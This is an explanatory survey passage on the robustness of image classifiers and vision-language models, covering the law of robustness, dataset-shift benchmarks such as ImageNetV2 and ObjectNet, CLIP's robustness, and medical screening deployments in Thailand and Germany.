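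Take n training examples, each made of d numbers, and a model with p parameters. Some of the labels are noisy, so even the best possible rule would not match them all. If the model nevertheless fits the training labels more closely than that rule would, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd / p).

Fitting n labels generally takes only about n parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images (n) with 3,072 input dimensions each (d), so about 50,000 parameters could be enough. But by this formula, the model's Lipschitz constant would be at least about 55, for images scaled so that typical distances are around 1. Lowering it to about 1 would require nd parameters, or 154 million.

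The proof counts how many functions a model can represent. In a simplified version, a coin toss decides whether each label is +1 or −1.

1. Choose one function f before seeing the data. In high dimensions, a smooth function is close to its average value almost everywhere. It therefore can't often be near both +1 and −1, and at least one of these values occurs with a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
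2. About half the training examples have the label that f rarely produces. The probability that f fits all n examples is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model that can represent N different functions has N chances to fit the data. The probability that any of them succeeds is at most N × exp(−nd/L²).
4. If each parameter is stored with limited precision, the logarithm of N is roughly proportional to p. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

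The first step assumes that every smooth function of the data stays close to its average on nearly all inputs. Bubeck and Sellke also call this assumption isoperimetry. It holds for points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, and for some curved surfaces with fewer dimensions than the space around them. The full theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions, and requires that the parameters be limited in size and that the output change smoothly as they vary.

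The noise matters because without it the correct rule might be smooth and simple enough for a small model to learn. The law therefore concerns models that memorise noise in their training labels. On Nakkiran's black and white images, for example, a network became fragile when it fitted the wrong labels but stayed robust when training stopped early. Bubeck and Sellke mention early stopping as a possible way around the law. Copying a large robust model into a small one does not avoid the law, because the small model is still subject to nearly the same limit.

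About nd parameters are also enough to fit n training examples in d dimensions smoothly. A model can store every example and put a smooth bump of the right height around each, which takes n(d + 1) numbers. On a high-dimensional sphere, however, a new random point would almost certainly lie outside every bump and get a score of zero. This model is stable around its training examples but useless elsewhere, so having enough parameters does not guarantee robust accuracy on new images.

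### From the formula to real networks

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% when the network reached roughly 200,000 parameters, and rose to about 95% at 3 million. The images vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways, and if their effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law requires 1 million to 10 million parameters. That range is much closer to the experimental results than the tens of thousands of parameters implied by a rule of one parameter per example.

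For ImageNet, they assumed 14 million images and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values. The law then requires 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, but the networks researchers had trained to be robust on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion. The lack of robust ImageNet models might therefore be due simply to networks still being too small.

They called this comparison "highly speculative". Their law concerns the fit to the training data and the Lipschitz constant, while the MNIST experiments measured accuracy on new images under attack. The law also uses Euclidean distance, while the attacks limited the largest change to any pixel. It is unclear what counts as noise in a dataset with few wrong labels, and the effective dimension is very uncertain. They cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, which would lower the requirement to roughly 560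 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. They had reason to expect a higher effective dimension, because data packed into a small region can behave as if it had more dimensions.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about how the data are spread and required only that they lie in a bounded region. The limit then becomes

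L ≥ √(n / p),

again ignoring constants. About n parameters might therefore be enough, instead of nd. Wu and colleagues think this fits practice better, since models with about a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly. But a weaker limit that covers more kinds of data doesn't cancel the stronger one where isoperimetry holds. Nor does it show that n parameters are actually enough for photographs.

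Their other limit is that L must be at least of order n^(1/d), whatever the model's size. As more points fill a bounded region, some eventually lie close together, and a model that fits their conflicting noisy labels has to change steeply between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that very large datasets can hurt robustness. The effect is tiny for ordinary datasets, since n^(1/d) is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10 with 3,072 dimensions and 1.7 with 20. They suggest using less data or adding extra dimensions to the inputs. Adding dimensions may not help in practice, because AutoAttack still reduced the accuracy of Bai and colleagues' network to zero when the images were padded.

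The Lipschitz constant L is also an awkward measure of a classifier's robustness. Scaling up all the scores, as defensive distillation did, raises L without changing any answer. L also depends only on where the scores change fastest, so a large value doesn't show that most images are vulnerable. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect this distance.

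They proved that a classifier which fits noisy labels too closely has an average distance of at most order

√(p / nd),

apart from a small term that does not depend on p. With p close to n, this is of order 1/√d, so most inputs must lie close to the boundary. A large average distance again requires about nd parameters. The theorem assumes isoperimetry and a finite set of possible classifiers, and von Berg and colleagues prove a version for infinite sets using a related measure based on the scores. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances and higher test accuracy.

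Bubeck and Sellke had left open how their law relates to performance on new data under attack. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proved part of the connection. A smooth model that fits noisy labels too closely must do worse on new inputs than on its training inputs when both are under the same small attacks, because it has matched the noise in the training labels but cannot predict the noise in new ones.

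### Problems that no network of fixed size can solve stably

Under the law of robustness, a small model can be stable if it doesn't fit the noise. *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) shows that for some problems without noisy labels, every accurate network of a fixed size is unstable, even though a stable and accurate network of another size exists.

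In a simplified example, a square has 100 vertical stripes labelled 0 and 1 in turn. Each data point's vertical coordinate is 0 for one label and 0.000001 for the other. A small network can classify every point correctly from this coordinate alone, but an attacker can then reverse its answer by moving a point up or down by 0.000001. To be stable, the network must ignore the vertical coordinate and follow the stripes. If it has one hidden layer of 10 standard units, which replace negative numbers with zero, its output has at most 11 straight pieces along any line. Its answer can therefore change at most 11 times, too few to follow 100 stripes. A wider network could follow them, but adding more stripes would bring back the same problem.

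The theorem covers infinitely many labelling rules and, for each of them, infinitely many ways of drawing the data. Once the size of the network is fixed and there are enough data points, the following holds with high probability:

- Some network of that size classifies all the training and validation points correctly.
- Every network of that size fails near some of those points. A single tiny change to at most two coordinates works on all of them, and it can be as small as the attacker likes.
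- A different network is correct on every point and in a small region around each one. Its size depends on the data.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no training method that fixes the network's size in advance can solve these problems. That includes adversarial training, which changes the weights but not the size. More data can make things worse, because the same network has to handle more points. The unstable tag is a pure example of a non-robust feature.

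The theorem applies to infinitely many problems, but not necessarily to all problems or even typical ones. Nakkiran's task of telling black images from white ones, for example, has a simple classifier of fixed size that is both accurate and stable. The theorem would have to apply to photographs to explain why image networks fail, and its statement does not establish that it does. Bastounis and colleagues say that the result rules out only solutions that keep the present method.

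The numbers in the theorem also limit what it can tell engineers. To guarantee even one failure, the amount of data must be at least a constant times

[(N₁ + 1) × (N₂ + 1) × …]^(3/2),

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers. For three hidden layers of 1,000 units, this comes to about 30 trillion points if the constant is 1. The region in which the other network is guaranteed to be stable is extremely small, too. With a constant of 1, 10,000 training points and a 10% chance that the guarantee fails, its radius is 10⁻²⁰, whereas a budget of 8/255 is about 0.03. The result proves that fixing a network's size can rule out stability in principle. It says very little about the failures that AutoAttack finds on CIFAR-10.

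Another theorem in the same work shows that for some standard training problems, a network with close to the lowest possible loss exists, but no algorithm, even a randomized one, can find such a network with probability above one half. Proving that a good network exists is therefore not always enough to show that training could produce it.

When a classifier's size is not limited, making it robust can require only a fairly small shift in its boundary. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied two-class problems in which the classifier may take any shape. They compared the boundary of a classifier trained to resist changes of size ε with that of the classifier that makes the fewest errors. The distance between the two boundaries is at most a constant times √ε, or a constant times ε if the best boundary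 is regular enough. This result does not directly limit the loss of accuracy, because a slight shift can still change many answers if many examples lie near the boundary, as in Tsipras and colleagues' task with 10,000 weak clues.

### How many images a network would call a cat

Salvatore and colleagues looked for the cause in trained networks instead of proving limits in advance. They studied the set of all images that a network classifies as, say, a cat with more than 90% probability, and called this set the network's perceptual manifold for cats. To sample it, they started from random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised the probability, until it passed 90%. They did this up to a million times for each class.

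They then measured in how many directions the resulting images vary. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is

(sum of λ)² ÷ (sum of λ²),

where each λ is the variance of the images along one of 3,072 perpendicular directions. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.04, because almost all the variation lies along one direction.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for the ordinary WideResNet that scores zero under attack, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. Another measure, based on the distances from each image to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. The network's true figure could be higher than 500 because this method underestimates high dimensions unless it has an enormous number of samples.

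The gap was wider with larger images. For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP, which uses text descriptions in place of classes, gave similar results. The ratio was just as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom", and the images CLIP matched to each looked like noise.

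Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set which extends in nearly every direction comes close to every possible image, including photographs of other things. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that has d dimensions inside a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d) / 6 + [max(0, √(d/6) − R)]²,

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The point and the ellipsoid's centre are both random, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. Two such coordinates differ by 1/6 on average when the difference is squared. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so each of these adds the full 1/6, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first R of that distance.

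With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 when d = 20 and 2 when d = 3,060. In a simulation with ellipsoids of a realistic size, the total squared distance fell from about 500 in low dimensions to about 50 in full dimension. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a distance of only 1.74. The formula explains why the distance shrinks as d grows, but not why it shrinks enough for the usual attacks to work.

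The test on real networks is therefore more important. Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench whose robust accuracy varied widely. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and random noise had to change more before these networks became confident. The squared distance was about 600 for networks with the lowest-dimensional sets and fell towards zero for those with the highest. Starting from photographs instead of noise gave slightly shorter distances but the same pattern. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 for photographs.

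The samples also looked different. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and its ratio for those classes was between 80 and 140. Another, with 43.21% robust accuracy, produced only noise, and its ratio for frogs was still 3,016. So a network can become considerably more robust while the images it classifies confidently still extend in almost every direction.

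None of the 18 networks had been trained to have a lower dimension, so the correlation wasn't produced deliberately. But it doesn't show that lowering the dimension makes a network robust, because adversarial training might cause both changes separately. The sampling method also links the two measurements. Every sample starts as noise, which already varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples remain almost pure noise and the measured dimension stays high.

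The 90% threshold could also exaggerate the trend. When robust networks classify a test image correctly, they typically give that class a probability of only 60% to 70%, while ordinary networks often give it 95% or more. Images that pass the threshold are therefore ones on which a robust network is unusually confident, but an ordinary network is about as confident as usual. Adjusting the threshold to each network's usual confidence would make the comparison fairer.

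The figures for people also need care, because they describe collections of photographs, not everything a person would recognise as a cat. People still recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise added, and that noise can point in any of the 3,072 directions. The noise images that networks label confidently are still a striking failure, similar to the one Nguyen and colleagues found in 2014. But the size of the gap between 3,060 and 10 depends on which images are included in the figure for people.

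### Using only a small part of the evidence

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) at the University of Iowa compared networks with the best possible classifier to find out how much of the weakness could be avoided. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, which appeared at ICLR in 2026, they proved that some networks can withstand only about 1/√d of the change that the best classifier can, where d is the number of input dimensions.

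The simplest case has d classes, each with a single example made of d random numbers. The examples are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest one can withstand changes of about half that distance, or about 39 when d = 3,072. A linear network that gives each example a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for every other class is much less robust. Its weights for each class must be perpendicular to the examples of all the other classes. The part of the class's own example that lies along those weights has a length of only around 1, while the whole example has a length of about 55. An attacker only has to change that small part, so the size of the change needed stays roughly constant however large d becomes.

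Gao and colleagues call it feature compression when an example contains plenty of evidence about its class but the network's decision depends on a small part of it. They proved similar results for linear networks with several layers and for a task with 2^d examples. For non-linear networks, they compared the direction in which the score changes fastest, which the attack follows, with the direction to the nearest example of another class. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1, moving towards that example changes the score only a tenth as fast as the attack does. The attack then needs about a tenth of the distance, if the gradient's size stays roughly the same. This is close to Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, and the cosine measures how much the tilt shortens the attack.

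In small linear networks with 12 inputs, the theory predicted that the change needed to fool the network would average 33% of what the best classifier could withstand, and the measured average was 36%. These averages cover 18 runs in which the weights resembled those the theory assumes, and exclude two equally accurate networks whose weights did not. The tests on real images were much smaller, with four ImageNet photographs of English springer spaniels. The attack needed a change of 6% to 8% of half the distance to the nearest photograph of an Afghan hound, and the theory predicted 3% to 8%.

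However, half the distance to the nearest hound is a poor estimate of an ideal classifier's limit, because a blend of the two photographs looks like a double exposure, and comparing pixels with stored photographs is not the best way to recognise dogs. The theorems mostly concern linear networks and random data, so they don't fully support the title's claim to have found "the root cause". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to extend the work to more general data, designs and training methods.

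The Iowa researchers also disagree with Ilyas and colleagues about non-robust features. In a University of Iowa statement (2026), Lu said that fragility is not just a result of such features in the training data. In the researchers' view, a non-robust feature may be a small piece of a robust one, so deleting it from the data would discard useful evidence, and the network should use the rest of the robust feature as well.

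### What each result would change

| Result | What would reduce the weakness | What extra parameters would do |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | An error rate extremely close to zero | Help only if they prevent errors |
| Bubeck and Sellke | About nd parameters, or not fitting the noise | Make a smooth fit possible |
| Bastounis and colleagues | A network whose size depends on the data | Help until the data outgrow the network |
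| Salvatore and colleagues | Confident answers for far fewer kinds of image | Unclear |
| Gao and colleagues | Decisions based on all the evidence that separates the classes | Nothing in their simplest case, where a wider hidden layer does not help |

Bubeck and Sellke's remedy is compatible with that of Bastounis and colleagues, since both call for networks that grow with the data. But size alone can't be enough. The ordinary WideResNet has about 36 million parameters. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 is about 20, as the nearest-neighbour estimate for photographs suggests, nd (the number of training images times the effective dimension) is only 1 million. The network has 36 times that many parameters and still classifies no images correctly under attack. With all 3,072 dimensions, nd would be 154 million and the network would be too small, so we can't use the law to tell whether the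 network is large enough until we know the effective dimension.

The fixes proposed by Salvatore and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues both concern what a network learns, and they fit together fairly well. A network that required all the evidence for a cat would reject most of the noise that it now accepts. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from the Iowa group, proposed a way to check for that evidence. A second model would partly reconstruct the input from the classifier's answer, and a mismatch with the real input would reveal an attack. This detector would need to be tested against attacks designed to pass its check, because Tramèr and colleagues used such an attack to break a detector built on another idea.

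A more direct experiment would be to train otherwise similar networks with and without a penalty on the dimension of the set of images they classify confidently, then attack each network with methods designed for it. If the penalty lowered the dimension without raising robust accuracy, the correlation across the 18 networks would probably be a side effect of adversarial training.

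## 2018 to 2026: performance outside the test set, in clinics and on roads

Most problems in deployed systems involve no attacker. For example, the camera may be out of focus, the room may be too bright, or a road crew may have closed a lane. In 2018 the main evidence that an image classifier could handle new photographs was its score on ImageNet, where the best networks had by some measures outperformed people. Researchers had tuned their networks against the same test photographs for years, and the usual worry was that they might have fitted the networks to those photographs instead of the task.

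### A second ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this by rebuilding the test set. They collected new photographs with roughly the same upload dates from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied many of the originals. Paid online workers followed the original instructions to select photographs that showed the named object. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs, ten for each class.

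Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%. With 10,000 photographs, chance explains about one point of the drop at most. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, networks' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

If networks had been fitting the old photographs, the newest ones should have lost the most, because their designers had the longest history of scores to learn from. But the ranking hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

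new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of slightly more than one point on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably a little harder, but they could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy by the same amount.

The change in accuracy depended on how the photographs were selected. For each one, Recht and colleagues recorded the selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. ImageNetV2 matches the original test's selection frequencies and averages 0.73. When the researchers used only photographs with a frequency of at least 0.7, which averaged 0.85, the loss shrank to 3.2 points. On the most often selected photographs, averaging 0.93, networks scored 2.1 points higher than on the original test. All three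 versions came from the same pool, and the researchers had removed wrong labels by hand. Accuracy still varied by about 14 points between versions, roughly the gap between the best and worst deep networks tested, excluding AlexNet and the small networks designed to match it.

The matching was flawed because some of the new photographs had scored well with about ten workers partly by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you toss each coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that land heads every time, they appear to match the rigged ones, but about half of their next tosses will be tails. Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the originals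 and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost on average remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

So most of the drop came from photographs that people also found less clear. This makes the result less alarming, but the problem remains, since most workers still recognised the objects.

Bad labels may account for some of the rest. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the original 50,000 test photographs and found about 12% of the labels wrong. To estimate the errors in ImageNetV2, they looked at photographs on which two very different models gave the same answer. On the original test, the shared answer was wrong 4.7% of the time by the corrected labels. On ImageNetV2, it conflicted with the label 11.2% of the time, and the researchers attribute the difference to at least 436 bad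 labels. This assumes that the two models are equally reliable on both sets, which the ImageNetV2 results put in doubt, so some of the 436 could be mistakes by the models.

### Snow, blur and odd angles

ImageNetV2 was supposed to resemble the original. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, changed the photographs on purpose, without aiming at any particular network. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. For each kind of damage, the score is

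corruption error = the network's total error over the five levels ÷ AlexNet's total error over the same levels.

Dividing by AlexNet's error stops the hardest kinds of damage from dominating the average. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. That improvement may partly reflect ResNet-50's better accuracy on undamaged photographs, where its error rate was 23.9% compared with AlexNet's 43.5%.

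Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared how much damaging the photographs raised each network's error. Suppose noise raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 80%, and a newer network's from 23.9% to 61%. The newer network's corruption error, which is its error on noisy photographs as a share of AlexNet's, is 76%. But noise raises its error by 37.1 points and AlexNet's by 36.5. In the actual results, the increase relative to AlexNet's hardly changed from AlexNet to ResNet. The newer networks did better on damaged photographs mainly because they were more accurate in general.

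A second collection, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which a photograph slides sideways one pixel at a time, tilts slightly or changes in some other small way. Networks changed their answers surprisingly often between neighbouring frames. One method that helped was a defence against adversarial examples. Attackers had already defeated it by searching for the worst change to an image, but it still made a network steadier under changes that nobody had chosen to cause errors.

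ObjectNet, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues released in 2019, varies the scene instead of damaging the picture. It shows everyday objects with random backgrounds, orientations and viewpoints. A chair might be lying on its side on a bed. Networks reportedly did about 40% to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, across the 113 classes the two share.

*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that the comparison mixed two tasks, because the networks had to classify whole cluttered scenes without knowing which object to label. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) isolated the objects before classifying them and recovered around 10% to 15% of the lost performance, but a large drop remained. Borji also found that people struggle to recognise the objects in many of the photographs, and that the photographs that were hard for networks tended to be hard for people too.

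### Effective robustness

A network can do better on ObjectNet or ImageNetV2 simply by being better at recognising objects. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, wanted to know whether any method did more than that. They compare a network's accuracy on the new test with the accuracy that ordinary networks usually reach there when they have the same score on the old test. The difference is its effective robustness:

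ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the curve through the ordinary networks. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted can serve as β. A network with 76% on ImageNet should then get 1.11 × 76 − 20.2, or about 64.2%, on ImageNetV2. If it gets 67%, its effective robustness is 2.8 points. Another network gets 85% on ImageNet and 74% on ImageNetV2. It classifies more of the new photographs correctly than the first network, but the line predicts 74.2%, so its effective robustness is close to zero.

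Effective robustness can be positive even when a training method lowers accuracy on both tests. Suppose a method takes a network from 76% on the old test and 64% on the new one to 60% and 49%. The line predicts 46.4% on the new test for a network with 60% on the old one, so effective robustness is now 2.6 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted test, and a useful method should raise both measures. In this example, relative robustness is minus 15 points.

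"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (2020) tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. Of these networks, 86 used a method meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or extra distortions during training. Most of these methods did not raise accuracy on natural shifts beyond what the networks' ordinary test accuracy predicted. Robustness to artificially damaged images was at best a weak predictor of robustness to new photographs.

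Adversarial training was a partial exception on video. Taori and colleagues took sets of neighbouring frames that look almost the same to a person and scored each network by its worst answer in each set. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one such test. But they were less accurate to begin with, and those with the ResNet-50 design had an average relative robustness of minus 8.5 points, which means they did worse on those frames, on average, than the ordinary ResNet-50.

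Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best of the highly accurate networks gained 1.1 to 2.1 points. A large dataset did not guarantee a gain, since one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23.

### CLIP and its training data

OpenAI's CLIP brought a much larger gain the next year. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million pictures and the words that accompanied them on the web. Training makes the networks' outputs similar for a picture and its own text, and different for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a dragonfly", one for each class, and chooses the closest. It can do this without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, an ability researchers call zero-shot classification.

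*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, CLIP lost about 6 points, while most ImageNet networks lost 12. A CLIP model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet would therefore get about 70% on ImageNetV2, almost 6 points above the trend line for ImageNet networks. The largest such gain Taori and colleagues had found was about 2 points.

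The paper gave the plausible explanation that a model never trained on ImageNet cannot learn patterns that hold only in that dataset. But CLIP differed from ordinary classifiers in several other ways, and many people thought that language had taught it more general concepts.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the amount of data, the kind of images in it, learning from text, the use of sentences at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to tell matching image-text pairs from mismatched ones. Earlier experiments had ruled out the amount of data, because training on a random part of a collection lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

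To test whether training on language makes image models more robust, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a CLIP model on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. The two models had roughly the same effective robustness, meaning accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on the standard test set predicts, and both were far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP model's training with OpenAI's already trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

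The researchers also tried the reverse, keeping the varied images and removing most of the language. They trained a network on about 15 million Flickr photographs without any text, then searched the captions for ImageNet class names and used the matches as ordinary labels. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

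Varying the test sentences in over a hundred ways produced no real gain in robustness, and neither did contrastive training on ImageNet alone. That left the variety of the images as the remaining explanation. Language mattered indirectly, since captions let engineers use pictures from all over the web without paying anyone to label them.

The case is strong, but the comparison covers much weaker models than OpenAI's. The CLIP model trained on captioned ImageNet photographs reached only 31.5% accuracy. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports the finding. CLIP models trained on several large web collections were robust to natural shifts, while those trained on captioned ImageNet photographs were not. Further training on ImageNet removed some of the robustness.

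If the training data explain the gain, it is less clear that CLIP learned to handle unfamiliar pictures. Its 400 million training images from the web probably include many sketches, paintings and objects at odd angles, so tests built from such pictures may have been more familiar to CLIP. Consistent with this, *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that, apart from natural shifts, CLIP generally did not improve on the corresponding standard networks.

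### Vision-language models in 2026

Current vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, handle most ordinary image damage well. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models with downloadable weights on 133 image alterations of varying kind and strength, and its main comparison covers nine of those models. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test that depends heavily on seeing the picture, about 65% to 90% of the mild alterations lowered a model's score by no more than one point.

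A few alterations did far more harm, and the worst one for each model lowered its score by 26 to 34 points. The visible damage to a picture did not reliably predict the drop in score. Strongly darkening a picture lowered the score by 1.6 points on average, while a mild "glass blur", which shifts pixels slightly as frosted glass would, lowered it by 8.1. Elastic stretching and enlarging by resampling were among the most harmful alterations.

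The drops are more serious than they look because a model can guess many answers from the question alone. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% with the pictures and 42.0% without them. The most damaging alteration lowered its score by 30.2 points, nearly two thirds of the 48.2 points that the pictures had added.

Some of the failures may come from flaws in the test. Turning pictures upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 strongest graded alterations did, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1 points. Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers, but these alterations can change the right answer when a question asks which object is on top or what colour a car is.

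Commercial models show the same unevenness. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) added visual noise to questions about spatial and physical reasoning. At the strongest noise level, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 0.1 points, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 1.1 and Claude Opus 5 lost 6.1. In *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026), where a model has to work out how to operate an appliance from what it sees, strong blur cut Gemini 3 Flash's success rate by 16.5 points, from 55.0% to 38.5%. The tasks and models differ, so these results can't show that blur is generally worse than noise, but good results with one kind of image damage don't guarantee good results with another.

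Volkov and colleagues' new labels mark the photographs in which the object is a toy, a drawing or another imitation, which allows models to be compared on natural variation. GPT-5.4 scored 75.6% on these photographs, 2.3 points lower than on single-label photographs overall. EfficientNetV2, a conventional ImageNet classifier, dropped 9.8 points, from 88.8% to 79.0%, but was still more accurate than GPT-5.4 on the imitations.

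Part of that lower accuracy comes from how researchers test such models. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) found that some tests counted an answer as wrong whenever its wording was not on the list of classes. Others overstated the models' accuracy by offering only a few alternatives that were easy to rule out. With corrected labels for 625 classes, GPT-4o trailed the best conventional classifier by 7.7 points instead of 13.7.

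*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, November 2026) presents a harder test. It uses changes larger than a tiny adjustment to pixels but smaller than a switch to a completely different collection of pictures. A program starts with a plain caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model adds another object, a description or a new background, and a filter discards captions that read unnaturally. An image generator draws a picture for each remaining caption, and a detector checks that the dragonfly is still visible. The program keeps the caption whose picture is hardest for a weak model, adds another change and repeats the process up to three times.

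Accuracy fell by about 45% on classification and about 23% on questions about pictures. The pictures that were hard for the weak model, a ResNet-50 in the classification tests, were also hard for stronger models of quite different designs, so the models share weaknesses. But the pictures don't represent what a camera would normally capture. One caption puts the dragonfly on a porcelain teacup, surrounded by tiny orbiting planets. The program also searches for difficult pictures, and another network, rather than a person, confirms that the object is there. The drops show that such failures are easy to find, but they provide little evidence of how often a user would encounter one.

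### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

In medicine, the shift often begins before the network receives any data. Google had trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, from photographs of the eye. On stored photographs, it was about as accurate as specialists and correctly graded more than 90% of both diseased and healthy eyes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines its use in 11 Thai clinics.

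For safety, the system rejected photographs if their quality was too low. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838, or 21%. Nurses took the photographs in busy clinics, and few had a room they could darken properly. When the system rejected a photograph, the patient was supposed to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections also delayed screening.

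The rejections are a sensible response to distribution shift, since a wrong grade could lead to someone losing their sight. But accuracy figures leave them out. If a system rejects 21% of photographs and grades 95% of the rest correctly, only 75% of all the photographs get a correct grade.

Later results from Thailand were much better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same photographs, and both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The network remained largely accurate outside the laboratory. Much of the earlier trouble came from lighting, internet connections and referral arrangements.

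Breast screening provides the largest field evidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 463,094 women at 12 sites in Germany. Radiologists who used an AI system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests. The study did not assign women to the two groups at random, and radiologists made every final decision. It therefore shows that radiologists using the system did well on average across many sites and machines, but not how the network would do alone on an unusual scan.

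The X-ray systems that had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from were built from research datasets, while the German and Thai systems were used on real patients, with people checking their results.

The most striking recent scores for diagnosis by conversation come from simulations. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI described a test in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist doctors worked through written cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard published cases, the system was right 83% of the time and the doctors 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. These large differences in average ability were measured with simulated patients, who answer every question, and simulated tests, which always come back readable. Such a simulation leaves out the steps that caused trouble in the Thai clinics.

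### The death in Tempe

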